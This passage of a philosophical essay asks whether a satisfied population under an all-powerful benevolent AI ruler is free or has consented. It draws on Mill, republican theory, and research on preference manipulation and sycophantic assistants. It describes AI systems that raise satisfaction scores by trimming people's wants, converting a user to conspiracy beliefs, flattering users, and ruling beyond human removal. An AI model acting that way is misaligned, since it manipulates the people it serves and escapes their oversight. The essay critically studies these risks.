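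Ellen's vow came close to the contract that Mill would not enforce. Even if she understood it perfectly and would make it again today, her consent could justify her husband's authority at most until she changed her mind, and in 1865 changing her mind had almost no legal effect. When a whole people irrevocably accepts a ruler, there is the further objection that the agreement binds children born after their parents made it. In principle, a right to withdraw would meet both objections. But people who have adapted as thoroughly as the wife who never thinks of going to court would also need someone to keep the alternatives familiar enough that withdrawing could occur to them.

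## A satisfied population under benevolent AI control

An AI system could put a whole population in Ellen's position, and unlike her husband, it would not grow old. Suppose one system runs a country's courts, money, power stations and hospitals, and nobody can overrule it by force. It treats everyone well. In the yearly survey, 97 per cent of adults say they are content and approve of how it governs. In another version, five people own the system and govern through it, just as kindly.

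Joan, who is forty, lives there. She once wanted to sit on the town council, which still meets but no longer decides anything, and she rarely thinks about it now. When a visitor asks how she finds her life, she says she is content. Any of Ellen's four histories could explain this answer. She may even be hiding discontent, because she knows that the system records what people say and could start punishing them at any time, although it has never punished anyone.

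### A kind master

The computer scientist Marvin Minsky remarked that, if we were lucky, intelligent machines might keep us as pets. Sparrow, who applied Pettit's theory to AI, thinks that even this outcome would be bad. *Freedom, AI and God* (Luck 2024) sets out Sparrow's argument in steps. People should want to be free, so they should not want anything to dominate them. A friendly AI far more intelligent than any human could interfere in their choices at will, because they would have no reliable way to control it. They should therefore not want such an AI to exist.

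Sparrow considers several ways a superintelligent AI might avoid dominating people. An AI that interfered only for people's own good would still be a dictator, though a benevolent one. An AI that asked people what they wanted and acted on their answers would be better. But citizens ultimately control a government because they can overthrow it, and he doubts that anyone could overthrow a superintelligence. Designers might try to build an AI that could never want to act against human interests. He doubts they could, and isn't sure that anything so limited would count as an agent.

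Luck answers that most people can't form a desire to torture a child for fun, yet they are still agents. If Joan's system really could not turn against her, it would be hard to call it a doorkeeper, but anyone who could alter its design would be a doorkeeper.

According to Hamilton's *Digital Domination* (2025), Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram go further, arguing that an algorithm can't dominate anybody because it has no will of its own. They add that government by algorithm could even reduce domination by leaving less to officials' discretion, but they accept that an algorithm might transmit its creators' will. Their argument therefore doesn't clear the five owners of domination, since the owners have wills. It may clear the system that rules alone, but Joan has no more control over her life if the thing that controls it has no will.

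Luck's main reply to Sparrow is to put God in the place of the AI. Nobody could overthrow an all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good God, or meet him as an equal, so Sparrow's reasons for saying that a friendly AI would dominate people apply to God too. Yet many people would like such a God to exist, including some who don't believe in one. Anyone who would like this has to reject one of Sparrow's premises. Luck suggests rejecting the premise that people should want to be free, if "free" means completely free.

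To support this, Luck imagines that humanity grows decadent with the help of a friendly AI and decides to destroy or subdue every alien civilisation that might threaten its luxury. The plan succeeds in one future, where the AI can never act against human interests, but in another the AI stops it. The second AI dominates people, yet it is clearly the better one. Luck concludes that people should want to be *optimally free*, meaning as free as possible while something can still stop them when that is right.

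The example is persuasive about preventing an atrocity, but much less so about Joan's country, where the system also runs the hospitals and has made the council pointless. Luck's other comparison is with parents, who have to dominate their children to some extent to care for them properly. But Luck doesn't claim that adults resemble children in the relevant ways. Parental power is also supposed to end, and Mill's appeal to men's memories of leaving home depended on the fact that it had.

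Luck accepts that the AI would leave people less free, and argues only that this might be worth it. The argument doesn't rely on anyone's contentment, because an AI that interfered only when it was right to do so could stop a furious population as legitimately as a happy one. Joan's approval could at most be evidence that her system is the right kind of dominator, and whether it is good evidence depends on how the system obtained it. Luck isn't confident that a friendly AI would be the right kind.

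### Six things out of ten

Suppose the designers told the system to maximise satisfaction, measured as the share of people's wants that are met. If people want ten things and get six, the score is 60 per cent. The system can raise it to 100 per cent either by supplying the other four or by getting people to want only the six things they already have.

If people want *n* things and get *g* of them, supplying one more raises the score by 1/*n*, while removing an unmet want raises it by *g*/(*n*(*n* − 1)). Removing a want is therefore worth *g*/(*n* − 1) times as much as meeting it. With ten wants and six met, that is two-thirds, so the system does better by removing a want whenever this takes less than two-thirds of the effort of meeting it. With seven wants and six met, removing the last want is worth as much as meeting it. Removing wants thus becomes more worthwhile, relative to meeting them,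 as people get closer to complete satisfaction. It is also likely to be easy in Joan's case, since talking people out of wanting a say in government takes less effort than giving each of them one.

A different score would not necessarily help. If the designers counted the number of satisfied wants instead of the share of wants satisfied, the system could not raise its score by removing unsatisfied wants, but it could do so by giving people new wants that were easy to satisfy.

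In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) raised a related problem with some researchers' proposal that AI should infer people's preferences from their behaviour and help satisfy them. Gabriel quoted Sen's observation that people with few opportunities and little hope may be more easily reconciled to deprivation, and warned that an AI relying on their preferences would be using data that reflected entrenched discrimination. Those people had adapted before the AI arrived, whereas Joan's system could itself cause the adaptation.

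Carroll, Foote and colleagues formalized this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). They let θ stand for everything about a person that affects how she evaluates things, including her preferences, and let *R*_θ be the score she would give to what happens. Since the AI can change θ, somebody has to decide which version of her does the scoring. If the version of her at each moment scores that moment, the total is the sum of *R*_θₜ over all times *t*.

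In their example, Bob doesn't want an AI system to show him conspiracy theories, but if it does, he will become a conspiracy theorist and want more. He scores the first exposure at −100 and each later one at 100. Over any period longer than two steps, the system gets the highest total by converting him and then showing him conspiracy theories from then on. Carroll and colleagues also prove a general result for simple cases in which a person's preferences can change once and never change back. If the change makes possible a higher average satisfaction than she could ever reach without it, a system that maximises her satisfaction over a long enough period will always change her preferences.

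They compare eight objectives that designers might choose. The table applies these to the invented example over two years. The system either leaves people's wants alone or spends the first year reducing them, and either way people get the same six things in both years. Each figure is the sum of the two years' percentages, assuming that the wants would not have changed by themselves.

| Objective | Leave wants alone | Trim wants |
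|---|---|---|
| Real-time: the wants people have each year | 120 | 160 |
| Final: the wants they end up with | 120 | 200 |
| Initial: the wants they started with | 120 | 120 |
| Natural shifts: the wants they would have had without the system | 120 | 120 |
| Constrained real-time: as real-time, but the system may not alter how wants develop | 120 | Forbidden |
| Myopic: the first year only | 60 | 60 |
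| Privileged: the wants the designers consider correct | Depends on the designers | Depends on the designers |
| ParetoUD: no version of a person may do worse than without the system | Allowed | Allowed |

Judging by people's final wants is the worst choice here, because it retroactively counts the year in which they lacked four things they wanted as a year of complete satisfaction. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings is similar, since people rate a response after it may already have influenced them.

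The real-time objective also rewards trimming wants, though less, and the privileged objective might, depending on what the designers consider correct. The other objectives don't reward it in this example, but they have other faults. A system that serves people's initial wants will keep serving them after people have good reasons to change, and it can make people miserable. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that served his initial ambition would make him a poet and keep him one. The constrained objective prevents the system from helping people improve their preferences, and a myopic system would still trim wants if trimming worked immediately.

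Carroll and colleagues designed ParetoUD to permit only changes that are unambiguously good, and it is so strict that it often permits nothing. Yet it allows a person's wants to be trimmed from ten things to the six she already has, because she has the same six things with or without the trimming, and so is no worse off by either set of wants. To rule trimming out, the designers would have to record that she objects to having her wants changed. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their framework cannot directly express such preferences.

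They also show that the same numbers can fit an account in which the influence is good, so a score can't distinguish conditioning from education. The programme in Andhra Pradesh made women less content by telling them about their water, and a system that maximised satisfaction would have had a reason to cancel it.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues against treating preferences as the target of alignment. It proposes that each AI system instead meet standards suited to its role, such as those of a good assistant, and that the people affected negotiate these standards. Trimming people's wants could violate such a standard even if nobody complained. But if the system had already shaped the negotiators' wants, they might agree to a standard that allowed the trimming to continue.

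### What users of AI assistants approve of

No country is governed like Joan's, but researchers can already study whether people approve of AI that distorts their judgement. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations between consumers and the AI assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could lead a user to false beliefs, to value judgements that were not authentically hers, or to actions that didn't fit her values. They mostly measured this potential for harm instead of actual harm, because they could seldom tell from a transcript what a user valued or did next. One version of Claude screened out irrelevant conversations and another rated the rest. It rated the potential for false belief as severe when, for example, Claude had confirmed a user's delusion.

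The table combines their results with rates from a summary by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. The approval figures come from a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down.

| What was distorted | Severe potential | Signs that distortion had occurred | Approval where potential was moderate or severe | Approval where distortion had apparently occurred |
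|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | About 1 in 1,300 | 0.048% | Above baseline | Above baseline |
| Value judgements | About 1 in 2,100 | None found | Above baseline | Below baseline |
| Actions | About 1 in 6,000 | 0.018% | Above baseline | Below baseline |

These rates are low, but mild potential was much more common, at 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 for each kind. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential. Users mostly asked for what they got, such as Claude's judgement of who was right in a quarrel or a message ending a relationship, and they rarely pushed back.

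Approval fell once people had acted against their own values, which seems encouraging. But Sharma and colleagues often identified these cases by the user's regret (one user who had sent a message drafted by Claude complained that "it wasn't me"), and people who say they regret something tend to rate it badly. This method would miss users who acted against their values without noticing. Users who had adopted false beliefs and apparently acted on them mostly expressed no regret, and they went on approving. If Joan's system had misled her, she might approve of it in much the same way.

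The study is also limited to one company's assistant, and it follows conversations, not people. Claude's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95 per cent of the time, which leaves room for error when severe cases are so rare. People who rate conversations may differ from other users, and nobody knows how they would have rated a better answer. Sharma and colleagues also found that moderate and severe potential became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, but couldn't tell whether the assistant, its users or the people choosing to give ratings had changed.

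Approval matters partly because developers train assistants using preference models, programs that predict which responses people will prefer. Sharma and colleagues used one such model to score up to 32 answers to each of 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies. Picking the highest-scoring answers did not substantially change how often the replies were disempowering. Training on such a model may not cause disempowering replies, but it offers little protection against them.

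Experiments provide better evidence about causes. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies of an assistant that affirmed whatever its users thought. In the longest, 1,364 people in the United States spent three weeks discussing personal matters with a flattering, neutral or challenging assistant, or using no assistant. By the end, people with the flattering assistant were nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask their close friends and family. They also rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 among people with the neutral assistant, although they spent no less time with others.

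In another of the studies, 500 people tried all three assistants without knowing which was which, and 54.6 per cent most wanted to continue with the flattering one. They tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging assistant more often praised its objectivity.

A difference of 0.19 points is small, and three weeks is a short time. But the result suggests that a ruler could also score well on a survey by making the alternatives less satisfying by comparison. These participants lost no options, and their friends were as available as before, yet they were slightly less satisfied with other people's company. Unlike Joan, they could also stop using the assistant whenever they liked.

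### Changing the terms of the rule

Joan's case doesn't specify how the system came to power, and some of the possible answers would strengthen its claim to have people's consent. Suppose the adults of her country voted it in. Those who voted yes knowing what they were agreeing to gave it some permission, but those who voted no did not, and citizens usually accept losing a vote partly because there will be another. Forty years later, nobody under fifty-eight has voted on the system. If they approve of it, they are like Ellen's daughters, who might approve of the marriage laws without having agreed to anything.

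Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue in *Constructive Alignment* that a system can't really leave people's wishes alone, because people form preferences partly by using tools and even by answering questions about what they prefer. On their view, even Joan's yearly survey may shape what she wants. They propose to regulate how AI changes preferences over time, so that people aren't manipulated and can endorse the changes on reflection. This is more realistic than demanding that AI have no influence, but it faces the familiar problem that the system may also shape the standards people use when they reflect.

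In a lecture at the University of Oxford, the philosopher Philipp Koralus suggested philosophical discussion as a model for acceptable influence. When it is conducted well, one person's questions can change another's views, and those views remain the other person's own. Koralus contrasts this with a kind of "autocomplete for life", in which people achieve more and more while the judgement behind it stops being theirs. He admits that no sequence of questions separates a philosopher from a sophist, because the difference lies in whether they are trying to find the truth. Joan would therefore need to know what her system is trying to do, which she can't learn from the conversation alone. If it is trying to maximise her satisfaction, it isn't a philosopher in Koralus's sense.

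Being able to remove the system matters more than the original vote. If people can remove it every ten years, each decision to keep it is fresh evidence, and those who have come of age since the last decision get a say. But a legal right to remove it isn't enough. If nobody has learned to run a court or a power station without it, the choice is between the system and chaos, another Hobson's choice. Making the rule permanent could also raise its approval, since people in the blocked-exit experiment judged their society more favourably after reading that it would be hard to leave. A rise in approval just after people lose the power to remove the system therefore shouldn't count in its favour.

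People also have to see removing the ruler as worth considering, which is why independent sources of information matter. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour many AI systems with different standards over one system for everybody. Joan could then use a rival system, or a newspaper not run by any AI system, to compare her country with others. If her news, school and counsellor all depend on the ruler, even a visitor who trusts her honesty can't tell whether she has anything to compare her life with.

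The following table assumes the worst combination of conditions: people inherited the AI system's rule, nobody can revoke that rule, the system shaped people's wishes, and all information comes through the system. Sparrow and Hamilton have applied republican ideas to AI, but most of the other verdicts extend views developed for quite different cases.

| View | Are these people free? | Have they consented? | What would help most? |
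|---|---|---|---|
| Mill | No, because they have no say in their own affairs, however well the system manages them | No, because they would approve whether or not the rule suited them | Letting them try other arrangements |
| Elster | Their preferences are probably not autonomous | Their approval can't justify closing the options that would have changed it | Options that they know are open |
| Nussbaum | No, because they lack control over their political environment | Approval doesn't cancel an entitlement | A real share in decisions, which they may decline to use |
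| Procedural theorists | They may be autonomous if they would accept how their wishes arose | They could consent, but only by an informed and voluntary act, and nobody asked them | Independent information |
| Khader | She would avoid calling them less autonomous, and would ask whether the rule makes them inferiors | Approval may be a sensible response to poor options, but it doesn't make inequality just | Equal standing and better options |
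| Republicans | No, because the ruler can interfere at will | Even real consent wouldn't end the domination if they couldn't take it back | Power to contest the rule and end it |
| Williams | His principle concerns legitimacy and doesn't settle this | Their acceptance doesn't count if the ruler's power produced it | Sources of belief that the ruler doesn't control |

Khader's objection is strongest against the five owners, who rank above everyone else. If the system rules alone, it may treat all human beings as one another's equals, and it isn't obvious that being subject to a machine makes anyone inferior in the sense that concerns her. Republicans face a similar doubt if Sparks and Jayaram are right that domination requires a will. Khader and the republicans could both answer that people have still lost joint control over their society. That loss is serious, but it is not quite the same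 as Ellen's, because here no other person gains the control that people lose.

Mill's exception for peoples not yet ready to govern themselves makes his verdict less secure. A defender of the system could argue that all human beings are in that position compared with a superintelligence. Anyone who relies on Mill here has to reject both the exception and the defender's use of it.

In the best case, informed people voted the system in, it argues with them openly, they can check what it tells them against rival sources, and enough of them keep the skills to replace it at the next vote. Most objections about consent then no longer apply, at least for those who voted yes. Republicans might accept the system as an unusually powerful civil service. If 97 per cent of people in that country said they were content, the figure would mean much more than it does in Joan's country.

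### A people that chooses to adapt

Suppose the citizens of another country expect AI rule to give them long and comfortable lives, but also expect to resent having no say. The AI offers to remove their wish for political power. After years of open debate, with good alternatives still available, each adult decides for herself, and most accept.

This looks like Elster's character planning, and the change can work without hiding anything from a woman who accepts it. Sharma and colleagues say that deference isn't disempowering in itself, and that adults sometimes enter relationships in which they give up authority. They worry more when this happens without informed consent, which she gave. Using a machine to produce her contentment doesn't seem to make it someone else's work, just as a drug that helps a smoker quit doesn't make the decision to quit someone else's.

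A citizen who agrees to a treatment that stops her minding which doors are closed to her is no freer afterwards because, as Berlin argued, the same doors are still closed. Her consent to the treatment is as valid as any other, but it does not settle whether she consented to the AI's rule. A patient who agrees to an anaesthetic has not agreed to every operation a surgeon might perform while she can't object. Citizens would likewise have to agree to the rule itself, on stated terms, before the treatment.

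Her later contentment cannot confirm that she chose well either, because the treatment would make her content whether the choice was wise or foolish. Ellen's answer still carried a little weight as evidence despite her training and fear. But the treated person is equally likely to say "I am content" whether or not she chose well, so hearing it should not change the visitor's estimate. The only useful testimony is what she said before the treatment.

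The citizens could improve on this by making the treatment temporary. Suppose it wears off for a month every ten years, and each person then decides whether to renew it. She would remember both conditions, as Mill's male readers remembered boyhood and independence. But her two selves might disagree, each finding the other's life pitiable, as Derek's do before and after he becomes a poet. Carroll and colleagues doubt that any formula can determine which self is right about her welfare.

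The question of consent is easier. A permission to rule someone lasts only while she can withdraw it, so if the untreated woman wants the system to stop, it has to stop, even if the treated woman would have been happier. Some people will think it unfair to give the untreated self this veto, because the treated self would lose a life she liked. But if the treated self had the veto, the agreement would be permanent in practice, since the treatment removes the wish that might lead her to use it.

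Her children have not agreed to any of this. If they grow up untreated, they will want the say their parents gave away, and the system will need their permission too. If their parents have them treated as infants, then within a lifetime nobody will remember wanting to govern, and the country will be much like Joan's, although everyone who accepted the treatment at the start did so knowingly.
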